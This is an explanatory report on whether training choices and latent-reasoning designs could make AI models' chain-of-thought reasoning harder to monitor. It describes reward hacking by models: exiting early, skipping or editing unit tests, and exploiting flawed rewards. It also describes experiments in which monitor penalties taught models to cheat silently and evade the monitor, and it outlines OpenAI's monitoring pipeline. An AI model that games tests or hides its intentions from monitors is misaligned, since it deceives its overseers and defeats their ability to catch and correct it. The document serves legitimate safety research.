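# Whether training choices that shape a model's internal reasoning could make AI systems harder to control

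## How reasoning models are trained and why their reasoning can be read

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers a question or takes an action. OpenAI popularised the approach in 2024 with o1. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and published details of its training. Raschka (2026) observed in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that reasoning models had become a standard part of new releases by July 2026.

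The written steps make the models better at hard problems. They also happen to be in ordinary language, and models that cheat on a task quite often write that they are about to do so. Developers therefore use monitors, which are people or, more usually, other AI models that read a model's reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour. AI companies, outside organisations and governments all run such monitors, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from the research organisation METR. In 2025 about forty researchers, many of them from competing laboratories, warned that the ability to monitor models' reasoning may be fragile, because it could depend on how developers currently train and build them. The dispute over that warning depends on a few facts about how the models compute and how training affects them.

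### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *Pourquoi une IA ne répond jamais deux fois pareil*, a French explainer from Clubic, uses the unfinished sentence "The cat sleeps on the…" as an example. The model might give "sofa" a probability of 40%, "rug" 30% and "bed" 20%, with the last 10% spread over thousands of other tokens. By default, the system draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the sentence, then repeats the calculation for the next token.

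That calculation runs through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in long lists of numbers, transforms them and passes the results to the next, and the last layer produces the probabilities. The numbers in between are the model's activations. Nobody can read activations the way they read a sentence. A field called mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what they represent. It has produced insights into how models work but few practical techniques for supervising their behaviour so far, according to *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, an autumn 2026 article in the newsletter Understanding AI. The chain of thought gets so much attention mostly because it is the one part of the model's intermediate work that comes out as text.

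### What each stage of training does to the reasoning

Developers build a reasoning model in stages, and every stage can change what ends up in the chain of thought.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it written by people. This teaches it to use words roughly as people do. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this habit a natural-language prior and relies on it heavily, because a model could in principle use tokens as a private code, but pretraining makes it more likely to use plain language. Pretraining also affects how much a model can work out without writing anything, which researchers call its no-CoT capability (CoT is short for chain of thought). In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), base models that predicted text better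 were also better at reasoning without a chain of thought.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to imitate worked examples. For a reasoning model, these examples usually include long chains of thought, and the model tends to pick up their style, whether terse or explicit. Developers often generate the examples with an earlier model, and they use model-generated data at other stages too. OpenAI found that such data can raise chain-of-thought controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about the content or phrasing of its written reasoning. Researchers track this because a model that can keep a topic out of its reasoning on request might also be able to keep it out for other reasons.

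The third stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the tokens that led to high rewards more likely. The scorer may compare the final answer with a known solution for mathematics, and run tests on the code for programming. When the reward depends only on the outcome, the chain of thought is not scored directly. Korbak and colleagues point out that training then treats the written reasoning much as it treats activations, improving it only insofar as it helps the model reach a rewarded answer. Training therefore doesn't directly penalize the model for writing bad intentions in its reasoning, even if stating them in its answer would lower the reward.

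A reward for correct answers also gives no credit for understandable reasoning. Developers do not always reward correctness alone. They may penalise long reasoning to save money, or reward a particular style. Even when they score only the final answer, what the model learns about writing answers can affect its reasoning, because the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) produce both. Optimisation pressure on reasoning means any training signal that directly or indirectly rewards or penalises what the chain of thought says. How much of this pressure it takes to make a model's reasoning less informative is a contested empirical question.

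### Text as working memory

Sometimes a model has already reached its answer, and its chain of thought is only a story attached to it. If that were always true, the points above would matter little. But for some tasks the model can't reach the answer without its chain of thought, because of how the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, works.

To produce one token, a transformer with 100 layers can perform at most 100 layers of computation in sequence, each depending on the one before. It can use activations from earlier tokens, but information still moves only from lower layers to higher ones. A result that first appears in layer 80 cannot return to layer 1 unless the model writes it down. The written token then becomes part of the input and passes through all 100 layers. Over 1,000 written tokens, the longest chain of dependent steps can reach 100,000 layers. In this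 sense, the text serves as working memory, where the model stores intermediate results to build on.

Some problems do not need this. To check whether a long list contains a given number, the model can split the list into pieces and handle them at the same time. In repeated squaring, by contrast, it squares a number, takes the remainder after dividing by some fixed number, squares that, and so on a thousand times. Each step needs the previous result, and no general shortcut is known. Following a row of cups through a long series of swaps is similar.

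*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) analyses mathematically how writing out steps affects what a transformer can solve. Earlier work had shown that without written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are roughly the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve however long the input grows, using gates for "and", "or", "not" and majority votes. The paper tightened this bound for models that store each number in a constant number of bits, showing that they can solve only problems in AC⁰, a strictly smaller class without the majority gates. With *T* written steps, the same kind of transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of *T* gates can solve. In experiments, as the theory predicted, writing out steps greatly improved accuracy on repeated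 squaring, composing permutations (the cups) and evaluating circuits, especially for models with few layers.

How much the model writes also matters. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that for one standard idealisation of the transformer, a chain of thought that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds essentially no computational power, and the model remains in TC⁰ or AC⁰. With no limit on the chain's length, the model can simulate any Turing machine, and so carry out any computation. In the proofs, much as in the cups example, the model writes down the state of the machine, reads it back, carries out one step and writes down the new state.

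These theorems describe how problems behave as inputs grow without limit, so they do not settle how hard a problem a particular model can solve without writing out its reasoning. That has to be measured, and it varies between models. The theorems also depend on the architecture. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, uses recurrent depth, a design in which some layers run more than once before the next token appears, so it gets more steps per token. And the theorems show where information must pass, but not that a person could understand it there. For that, Korbak and colleagues rely on the natural-language prior. Their externalised reasoning property holds that for sufficiently difficult tasks a transformer must use the chain of thought as working memory, and that by default humans can understand what it writes. Proofs support the first part, but the second is an observation about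 current models that training could change.

### Necessity and propensity

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a chain of thought to reveal misbehaviour. The model may need to write out its reasoning to do the task (necessity), or it may tend to write it out even when it does not need to (propensity).

The distinction affects what a monitor can conclude from finding nothing. If a model would need long planning to sabotage a project without getting caught, and could not do that planning in its activations, then a chain of thought with no trace of a plan is decent evidence that there was no plan. If the misdeed is simple, such as copying an answer left in a file, a clean chain of thought proves little, because the model may just not have mentioned it. Even then, monitoring can catch behaviour that might otherwise be missed, because models have written phrases like "Let's hack"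 and "Let's sabotage" before doing those things. But Korbak and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much of the success of monitoring so far comes from necessity and how much from propensity.

Even when a model needs to write out reasoning to reach an answer, only some of that reasoning must appear in the text, and the incriminating part might not be included. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports a small example. In tests where a multiple-choice question comes with a hint towards one answer, researchers had tended to attribute monitoring failures to the model settling on the hinted answer internally and making up a justification afterwards. But two small models, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3-4B, gave the hinted answer to some questions only when they wrote out their reasoning, and monitoring was still imperfect in those cases. The Frontier Model Forum,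 an industry body for frontier AI developers, also warns in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that monitoring the chain of thought will miss harms that need no complex reasoning, and recommends the method as one layer of defence among several. Whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning is an open question. It seems likely for schemes that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, but less likely for an agent that already has access to important systems and could do damage with one command.

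Training and design choices can weaken either the necessity or the propensity for a model to reason in readable text. Better pretraining, or an architecture with more steps per token, reduces necessity by letting a model do harder tasks without writing out its reasoning. A penalty on length, a reward for acceptable-sounding reasoning, or a model's knowledge that somebody is reading can reduce propensity. OpenAI measured capability without a chain of thought (CoT) and CoT controllability as proxies for monitorability, and concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their CoT as developers scale towards more intelligent systems. It rightly called both proxies imperfect, because a model that can omit something from its reasoning does not necessarily do so.

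Design and training choices can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. *A transformer architecture alteration to incentivise externalised reasoning* (2026) describes a way to let a model stop partway through its layers when a token is easy, combined with training that rewards it for using less computation per token. This pushes difficult reasoning out of the layers and into the text. The results are preliminary, and more pressure somewhat reduced output quality. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker, Anwar et al., 2026) targets propensity instead, adding a final stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's own output. This improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become less informative through compression, training against a monitor and fine-tuning on synthetic documents, respectively. Such damage is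 therefore at least partly reversible in the laboratory, though deliberately degraded models are an easier test than a frontier system whose reasoning has drifted for unknown reasons.

### Measuring monitorability

Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can tell from the available evidence what a model is doing. In an example from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model that cheats is more monitorable if its intention to cheat appears in its chain of thought.

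Faithfulness, the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer, is a different and more demanding property. A model might give a wrong account of how it multiplied two numbers and still write plainly that it is going to tamper with the tests. Its reasoning would be partly unfaithful but still adequate for catching the tampering. Guan, Wang and colleagues argue on these grounds in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI, that control does not require faithfulness. They also stress that monitorability depends on the monitor as much as on the model. For example, a monitor that knows no French could not check a model that reasons in French, even if the reasoning were honest.

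Their score has become common in the field. It multiplies two rates: the true-positive rate, which is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags, and the true-negative rate, the share of clean runs that it lets through. Take 100 traces (records of what a model wrote and did) in which the model misbehaved and 100 clean ones. If the monitor catches 90 of the bad traces and passes 95 of the clean ones, the score is

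$$0.90 \times 0.95 = 0.855.$$

A perfect monitor scores 1. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so 0.25 and not zero is the mark of pure guessing. One that flags everything scores 0, and so does one that flags nothing. (Papers often label the score g-mean², because it is the square of the geometric mean of the two rates.)

Plain accuracy would be misleading here. If only one run in 100 is bad, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time. F1, another common measure, falls when bad runs become rarer, even if the monitor is just as good. Models differ in how often they misbehave, so comparing them requires a score that doesn't depend on how common bad runs are. But such a score also doesn't reflect how many false alarms someone has to deal with. On 100 bad runs and 10,000 clean ones, the monitor from the example still scores 0.855, but 500 of its 590 alarms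 are false.

Researchers also have to know which runs were bad. Sometimes the setting makes it obvious. If a programming task is impossible and the model's code passes all the tests anyway, the model subverted the tests. In other evaluations, Guan and colleagues use mathematics problems with only a few known routes to a solution and check whether the monitor can find one of those routes in the reasoning. Bad runs are harder to identify when researchers plant a cue, such as a hint, and want to know whether it influenced the answer. Suppose a model picks a certain option 20 times in 100 without the hint and 70 times in 100 with it. The hint presumably accounts for about 50 of the 70, but no one can tell which 50. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) follows a variant of the score that Guan and colleagues designed for this situation.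 This variant measures whether the monitor flags at least the share of answers that the cue must have caused, and calculates the true-negative rate separately for runs with and without the cue.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses the same score on tests in mathematics, coding and science. The shared formula makes results look more comparable than they are, because each score depends on the monitor, the tasks and what the monitor sees (the chain of thought alone, the actions alone, or everything). *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), from Google DeepMind, instead has an AI model grade the reasoning for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the steps needed to reach the answer). This method is cheap to run, but it does not directly test whether a monitor catches anything.

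### The meaning of control

In this dispute, an AI system counts as harder to control when its developers or operators find it harder to detect, investigate and correct misbehaviour. This is close to what the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) means by oversight. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) uses the word to mean the ability to follow what agents do while people are using them and to work out afterwards how an incident happened. An earlier AISI report, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), likewise puts auditing and investigation alongside monitoring.

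OpenAI's monitoring system, as the company described it in October 2026, uses the chain of thought as one of several sources of evidence. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, lightweight classifiers first scan a model's activations for worrying patterns, and a random 5% of the activity they pass is sent for review anyway. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent conversations, reasoning and tool use. If something looks suspicious, an investigative agent reconstructs the sequence of events, and response teams can intervene. If the written reasoning became uninformative, the classifiers and the records of actions would remain, but the reviewer and the investigator would have less evidence, particularly about why an agent acted as it did. Without knowing why a model misbehaved, developers would struggle to choose the right correction.

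Monitorability is separate from alignment, which concerns whether a model is inclined to misbehave. A model that often cheats but reveals it in its reasoning is badly aligned but fairly easy to catch, while a model that almost never cheats might leave no readable sign when it does. A single training choice can improve one property and weaken the other. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that training directly on the reasoning process might make models behave much better but slightly less monitorable, and that a developer could reasonably accept that tradeoff.

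Guan and colleagues note that as models become better behaved, they produce fewer bad runs, and with too few, researchers can't estimate what share a monitor would catch. They propose also testing monitors on harmless properties, such as which theorem a model used. On current models, scores on the harmless tests correlate with scores on misbehaviour tests well enough to give the idea some support.

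## The case that training pressure teaches models to hide their reasoning

If a monitor can catch a model planning to cheat, a developer could also use it in training, lowering the model's reward whenever the monitor flags its reasoning. Critics warn that because the penalty depends on what the model writes, the model can avoid it either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. Reinforcement learning strengthens either behavior because both raise the reward.

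### The incentive to keep quiet

In an invented example, a model works on hard programming tasks and earns 1 if its code passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't. Honest work passes 30% of the time, so it earns 0.3 on average, while cheating always passes. The developer then adds a monitor that reads the chain of thought and subtracts 1 whenever it flags a plan to cheat. The monitor never flags honest work and always flags a written plan to cheat, but it flags only 10% of cheating when the model doesn't write the plan down.

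| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Cheats silently | 1 | 1 − (0.1 × 1) = 0.9 |

With the penalty, silent cheating earns three times as much reward as honest work. It remains the most rewarding option until the monitor flags more than 70% of it, so improving the monitor may not be enough. Without the penalty, the model still learns to cheat, but open and silent cheating earn the same reward, so the model can keep writing about its plans where the developer can read them.

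Suppose a model starts out working honestly in 50 attempts out of 100, cheating openly in 49 and cheating silently in 1. The average reward is then about 0.16. Honest work earns more than that, so at first training makes it more common while open cheating dies out, and the model seems to be improving. But silent cheating earns much more than the average, so its share keeps growing too. Once open cheating has nearly disappeared, silent cheating raises the average above 0.3, and training begins to discourage honest work. If the process runs to its end, cheating rises from half of all attempts to nearly all of them, but the monitor's flags fall from about 49% of attempts to 10%, so a developer who looked only at the flags would think the penalty had worked.

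### OpenAI's experiment with a coding agent

In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues reported something close to this pattern in a real model, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. This is the founding result of the argument. They first measured how much reading the model's reasoning helps a monitor detect misbehavior, then made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward.

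In the first part, the researchers monitored a frontier model while OpenAI was training it. The model was from the same family as o1 and o3-mini and was the company's most advanced at the time. Each task was to add features to a body of code so that its unit tests (short programs that check whether code behaves as it should) would pass. During training the model found two hacks that worked on nearly every task: ending the program before all the tests had run, and raising an error that made the testing software skip them. Reinforcement learning then quickly made these hacks more common.

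GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, served as the monitor. One version was given the monitored model's chain of thought along with its actions and outputs, and the other only the actions and outputs. The version with the chain of thought caught 95% of the instances of the two hacks, compared with 60% for the other. The gap was wider for the early exit (93% against 40%) than for the skipped tests (97% against 80%). Access to the reasoning didn't reduce false alarms. About 77% of the alarms from the version with access corresponded to one of the two hacks, compared with 81% for the other, but both were looking for any kind of misbehaviour, so some of the remaining alarms may have been right.

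These percentages cover only two crude hacks, which the researchers could find afterwards with a simple text search. The monitor also flagged more specialised hacks, such as copying from a reference solution that someone had left in the task files by mistake, but nobody knows how many of these it missed.

For the second part, Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced model in the same kind of coding environment. They deliberately made cheating easy by letting the model edit the tests, although its instructions forbade this. They counted a run as cheating if the code passed all the tests as the model left them but failed at least one of the original tests. This measure missed other kinds of cheating, such as writing the expected answers into the code, but inspection suggested that editing the tests was the hack the model learned most easily.

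When the model was rewarded only for passing tests, it cheated more and more as training went on, and its chain of thought described the cheating openly. By halfway through training, GPT-4o, now reading only the chain of thought, caught nearly all of the cheating. It caught more because the model's chain of thought had become more explicit, not because anyone had improved the monitor.

The researchers then changed the reward so that the model had to pass the tests without triggering the monitor. The new model produced more honest solutions and cheated less throughout training than the first. It still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor now caught almost none of it. In a typical case, the model wrote about possible causes of a bug and which files to check, then changed a test so that it would pass whether or not the bug was fixed. Without the independent check on cheating, the researchers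 could not have seen that this model was misaligned.

The result depends on what the monitor could see. Baker and colleagues showed it only the reasoning, to isolate the effect of pressure on the reasoning, and they acknowledge that such simple cheating could go undetected only because the monitor never saw the edited test. They also think a complicated hack would be harder to keep out of the reasoning, because the model might need to work it out in writing. They expect that obstacle to weaken as models get better at thinking without text.

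The researchers also used the same monitor as a filter after training. The model generated up to 32 solutions, stopping when one got past the monitor. Early in training, the model trained under the penalty produced more honest solutions than the filtered baseline and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, the penalised model's cheating solutions began to get past the filter much more often, while the baseline's rate stayed low. Midway through training, though, the baseline often used up all 32 attempts without producing anything the monitor would accept. That is expensive, but the developer can see that the model isn't working, which is arguably better than having a cheaper model that cheats undetected.

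Light pressure therefore helped, but heavy pressure backfired. Stopping between the two requires knowing where the turning point is, and Baker and colleagues could locate it only because they had built tasks on which they could detect cheating by other means. Developers usually have no such measure for a frontier model working across many kinds of task. The researchers concluded that it may be safer not to apply such pressure to the chain of thought and to accept a monitorability tax, meaning the extra cost or lost performance that comes with keeping reasoning readable. OpenAI's summary for a wider audience, *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), recommends against strong optimisation pressure on the reasoning of frontier models and urges "extreme caution" with even light supervision. It allows that later research may find a way to train reasoning directly without this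 drawback.

This advice conflicted with an older view in AI safety. Many researchers had favoured process supervision, which means rewarding a model for good intermediate steps as well as good results, because they thought it would produce models that are right for the right reasons. The research organisation Ought had called it "safety by construction". A penalty from a monitor is a form of process supervision, and in this experiment it made the model's reasoning harder to see. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers might still apply process supervision, but to only part of the chain of thought.

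Work on newer models now describes the systems in use better than Baker's experiment does. Guan and colleagues tested a broad range of frontier models and found them generally, though not perfectly, monitorable, with longer chains of thought usually easier to monitor. So Baker's result is evidence that direct pressure can teach a model to hide its cheating, but it doesn't show that released models have learned to do so. The worry has also widened beyond direct penalties. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, which presents this later work, lists changes in training data and continued scaling among the things that might erode monitorability.

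### The position paper of July 2025

Four months after the OpenAI experiment, Korbak and colleagues published a position paper asking the whole industry to act on the experiment's lesson. The paper has 41 authors, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and several other organisations outside the large companies. Bowen Baker is one of the three senior authors. Other authors include the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever, John Schulman and Samuel Bowman endorsed the paper. They all spoke for themselves and not necessarily for their employers, so the list shows how widely researchers shared the concern but committed no company to anything.

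The paper lists four ways monitorability could decline. One is direct supervision of the chain of thought, as in Baker's experiment. The paper counts milder forms too, such as training a model to reason more briefly, in a certain style or without offensive content. Another is indirect pressure, where training affects the reasoning even though the developer doesn't score it. The paper also lists new architectures that let a model reason without text.

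The remaining mechanism is drift, which requires no penalty. Before reasoning models, nearly all the training signal came from text that people had written or judged. Reinforcement learning on outcomes lacks that tie to human language. If developers devote much more computing power to it, models might move away from ordinary language because nothing rewards them for staying close to it. In earlier research, language models trained on outcome rewards drifted from legible English. A model that drifts this way has no incentive to hide its reasoning, but a monitor that can't follow the text is in much the same position as if the model were hiding it.

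Korbak and colleagues ask developers to create good evaluations of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the documents companies release alongside a model to describe its testing), and consider the scores when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. If monitorability falls during training, a developer might go back to an earlier saved version of the model. They don't propose a ban on training the chain of thought, and they say researchers don't yet know which kinds or amounts of training pressure make a model less monitorable.

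They make no recommendation on whether companies should show users the raw reasoning. Users could report problems they noticed, but publishing the reasoning also gives companies legal and reputational motives to train it to look harmless. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum made many of the same proposals, calling for standards to measure monitorability and for its use as a key metric in development and deployment. It expected the danger to come from both commercial and technical pressures.

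### How pressure reaches reasoning indirectly

A developer who follows OpenAI's advice and never penalises bad thoughts could still put pressure on the chain of thought. Researchers have proposed several ways this could happen, but there is less evidence for them than for the effect of direct penalties.

Training a model's answers may also change its reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Developers train final answers to be polite, harmless and agreeable to a preference model, which is a second model that predicts what human raters would like. If this training teaches the model never to say in an answer that it is about to break a rule, the model may also become less likely to say so in its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues and Baker and colleagues both describe this possibility, and later experiments have tested it.

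How much training on a model's output spills over into its reasoning should depend on how sharply the model separates thinking from answering. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that Anthropic's Claude models don't separate the two strongly and sometimes do their thinking in the output. Training on the output would then act on their thinking directly. This is Redwood's best guess at why Claude models put less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's models do. Redwood made the guess from outside Anthropic, without a controlled comparison to support it.

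Showing users a model's reasoning also creates pressure to train that reasoning. When someone asks for help with a dangerous chemical, the model may recall hazardous details in its reasoning before deciding to refuse, and the company can't show that reasoning to the user. Training the reasoning to comply with usage policies would solve this problem, but it could teach the model to leave things out of its reasoning. OpenAI proposed instead that a separate model write a clean summary for the user, with the original reasoning left unchanged.

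Summarizing a model's reasoning doesn't completely remove the pressure on it. If people compare two answers and the summaries influence which one they prefer, their preferences partly reflect the reasoning. The developer then trains a preference model on those choices and uses it to reward the next model. Even if that reward is based only on final answers, it may still push the next model toward reasoning that looks pleasant.

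Style training is more direct, because the developer rewards the reasoning itself, perhaps for being tidy, on topic or consistent in tone. Training a model to keep up a particular character would also be direct if the developer scored the reasoning along with the answers. Whether this does harm presumably depends on what the style lets the model say. A model can admit to cheating in short or cheerful sentences, but not if the style rules out admitting anything discreditable.

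Penalizing long reasoning saves the developer money but leaves less text for a monitor to read. The model might drop only padding, or it might learn to do more of its reasoning in its activations or to write in abbreviations that a monitor can't interpret. Baker and colleagues had not seen shorter reasoning cause a problem when they wrote their paper, but they were tracking the issue.

Even fixing flawed training tasks can put some pressure on models to hide their reasoning. OpenAI's researchers used the monitor to find and repair flaws in their tasks, but they could repair only what it flagged. Any hacks that left no trace in the reasoning kept earning rewards, so over many rounds of repair they could become a larger share of the hacks that remained. The researchers found no evidence that this had happened, but they raised the possibility because it could happen without anyone intending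 it and would be hard to notice.

Training pressure can also pass from one model to the next when newer models train on text that older ones wrote. In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it doesn't generally train models in ways that would directly encourage their reasoning to look a particular way. The main indirect incentive it knows of comes from transcripts of earlier models. Mythos Preview learned from these early in its training, and the earlier models had themselves learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

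The same report discloses that Anthropic unintentionally put direct pressure on the chain of thought. A technical error gave the code that calculated rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos Preview. The error affected office work, operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some cases, a preference model also received the reasoning. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know whether it changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets.

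The incident shows that a policy against training on reasoning is only as reliable as the checks that enforce it. Redwood Research points to a similar but much smaller error earlier, in Opus 4.6, and to a third case, Opus 4, in which Anthropic seems not to have been clear about whether it wanted to avoid such training. Redwood estimates that a process to catch most faulty training environments beforehand would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up. It also notes that Anthropic wasn't relying much on readable reasoning in its case for the model's safety, so the immediate harm was limited.

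### What the argument assumes

The incentive argument predicts hiding only with two further premises, that the misbehaviour persists under the penalty and that the model can learn to hide it more easily than to stop it.

Whether misbehaviour persists depends largely on the rest of the reward. In the invented example, honest work passed the tests 30% of the time. If the tasks were easier and honest work passed 95% of the time, its average reward would be 0.95, higher than the 0.9 for silent cheating. Fixing the tests so that cheating fails would have a similar effect. The argument is therefore strongest for hard tasks with flawed scoring. Baker and colleagues believe such tasks will remain common, and report that as OpenAI scaled up reinforcement learning, its models found more complex hacks that were harder to detect.

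A model that needs to plan its cheating in writing will succeed less often if it stays silent. If cheating without a written plan works only one time in four, then with the same 10% chance of a penalty, silent cheating earns 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15, which is less than honest work. In such cases, the model's need to reason in writing protects the developer. Redwood Research likewise expects pressure on the chain of thought mostly to change whether a model mentions things it doesn't need to write down, rather than to improve its silent reasoning.

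Training can reinforce only what a model sometimes does, so a model that never cheats silently never receives the 0.9 reward. In *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) give reasons to think that models don't easily learn to hide their reasoning. They divide the reward into a part that depends on the output and a part that depends on the text of the reasoning, then ask whether one honest text could satisfy both. If the model is rewarded for reasoning in capital letters, an honest text can, because the model can announce in capitals that it is going to hack the tests. But no honest text can satisfy both a penalty for mentioning hacks and an output reward that only hacking can earn. The researchers describe such rewards as in conflict and expect them to damage monitorability.

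They trained models on two tasks, inserting a hidden flaw into code and keeping track of a series of coin flips. Monitorability collapsed when the rewards conflicted and stayed high when they didn't. But the conflicting rewards were also much harder for the models to learn, which the researchers attribute to a strong initial tendency to reason openly. They think this may explain why some earlier experiments applied pressure and found no hidden reasoning. That explanation fits Baker's model, which improved before it began to deceive the monitor. It also means that a little accidental pressure, of the kind Anthropic reported, might have little effect, though the experiments don't show how much would be too much for a frontier model.

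Models may also learn to hide their cheating when their reasoning isn't penalized. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reports that on two sets of mathematical tasks, BigMath and Lean4, models trained only on the task reward began to hide their hacking, and the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply. The models wrote plausible reasoning with correct intermediate steps, then gave an output that exploited a flaw in the reward. Adding a penalty from the monitor slowed the spread of hacking but made the concealment develop faster and go further. When open and silent cheating earn the same reward, a model could learn either. In OpenAI's coding tasks, the model learned to cheat openly, perhaps because writing out the plan made the hack a more natural next step. Where a hack needs no planning, as may have been the case in the mathematical tasks,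 leaving the chain of thought unpenalized may not be enough to keep it informative.

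## The case that models built to reason without text will escape oversight

Training pressure can discourage a model from writing down its reasoning, and a change of design can remove the need to write it down. Korbak and colleagues argue for monitoring partly because an ordinary transformer must write a result down before its early layers can use it. Researchers have built models that avoid this need, either by running some layers again before producing a token or by passing the model's internal numbers straight into its next step. Both are forms of latent reasoning, meaning multi-step reasoning in a model's activations instead of its text. Critics fear that developers who adopt a little of it will find reasons to adopt more, until nobody can read how their models reach decisions.

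### Running the same layers again

The best-known open model with recurrent depth is Huginn, which Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) described in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. It has only eight layers. The first two turn the text so far into lists of numbers. The next four work on a separate list, called the state, which starts out as random noise. They combine the state with the output of the first two layers and produce a new state, which goes back into the same four layers for another pass. When the passes are over, the last two layers turn the state into probabilities for the next token. With 32 passes, the computation behind one token is

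$$2 + 4 \times 32 + 2 = 132$$

layers deep. Supplying the input again on every pass keeps the process stable; otherwise the result would depend on the random numbers it started from.

During training, the number of passes varied at random around an average of 32, so Huginn learned to give usable output after few passes or many. Users can therefore choose the number when they run the model. More passes improved its scores on reasoning tests, sometimes dramatically. At the top of the range, this 3.5-billion-parameter model used about as much computation as a 50-billion-parameter one. Extra passes stopped helping on easy questions after the first few, but they helped for longer on mathematical word problems.

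Geiping and colleagues think it wasteful to reduce a model's compute-heavy internal reasoning to one word at a time. Their looped design can be trained without worked examples of written reasoning and uses less memory than a long chain of thought. They also hope it can capture thinking that is hard to put into words, such as spatial or physical intuition. A monitor that reads text would miss that kind of thinking. But they present looping as an addition to written reasoning, not a replacement for it.

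It isn't clear that Huginn does much step-by-step reasoning in its loops. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) translated the model's intermediate states into words while it did arithmetic and found little evidence of structured hidden steps, though the method could have missed some. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Huginn did significantly better when it wrote out its reasoning than when it relied on loops alone. Even with written reasoning it scored no more than about 38%, which makes it a weak model by current standards. Its failure to reason well without writing is therefore weak evidence about what a much larger model could learn.

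### Passing the state forward in place of text

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, a method that lets a model reason without writing text. An ordinary model picks a token and feeds only that token back in as its next input. Coconut instead feeds the whole list of numbers from the model's last layer directly back in, which Hao and colleagues call a continuous thought. The model can produce several of these thoughts in a row and then switch back to words for its answer.

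Hao and colleagues trained their model in stages, starting with written solutions. Then they replaced the first written step with continuous thoughts, then the first two steps, and so on. They scored the model only on the remaining text, so nothing required a continuous thought to have the same content as the step it replaced, as long as it helped the model predict that text. They consider this an advantage, because the model may find better representations than human language offers. It also means a given thought may not translate into any sentence.

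Training can also adjust each of Coconut's thoughts, number by number, to suit the step that follows, because Coconut doesn't randomly draw a token between thoughts. In a model that reasons in words, that draw interrupts the chain of small numerical adjustments by which training improves the network. Redwood Research singles out training without this interruption as an especially likely way for a model's intermediate steps to lose any meaning people could recognise.

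Coconut outperformed written reasoning on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that require finding a path through a web of relations. The researchers trained both Coconut and the model that wrote out its steps from GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Coconut's internal steps seemed to hold several possible next moves at once and gradually drop the bad ones, whereas the writing model often committed early to a wrong path and then produced a false link to support it. But research on this design has mostly used small models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which analyses the internal steps of Coconut and a related method, used models of at most four billion parameters.

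A simple count shows why keeping several options open is easier in numbers than in words. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most

$$\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6 \text{ bits},$$

and usually less, because most words are partly predictable from the ones before. A list of 10,000 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can hold up to 160,000 bits, nearly 10,000 times as much. Huginn's real dimensions give a similar picture. Its vocabulary of 65,536 tokens allows exactly 16 bits per token, and its state of 5,280 numbers at 16 bits each allows 84,480.

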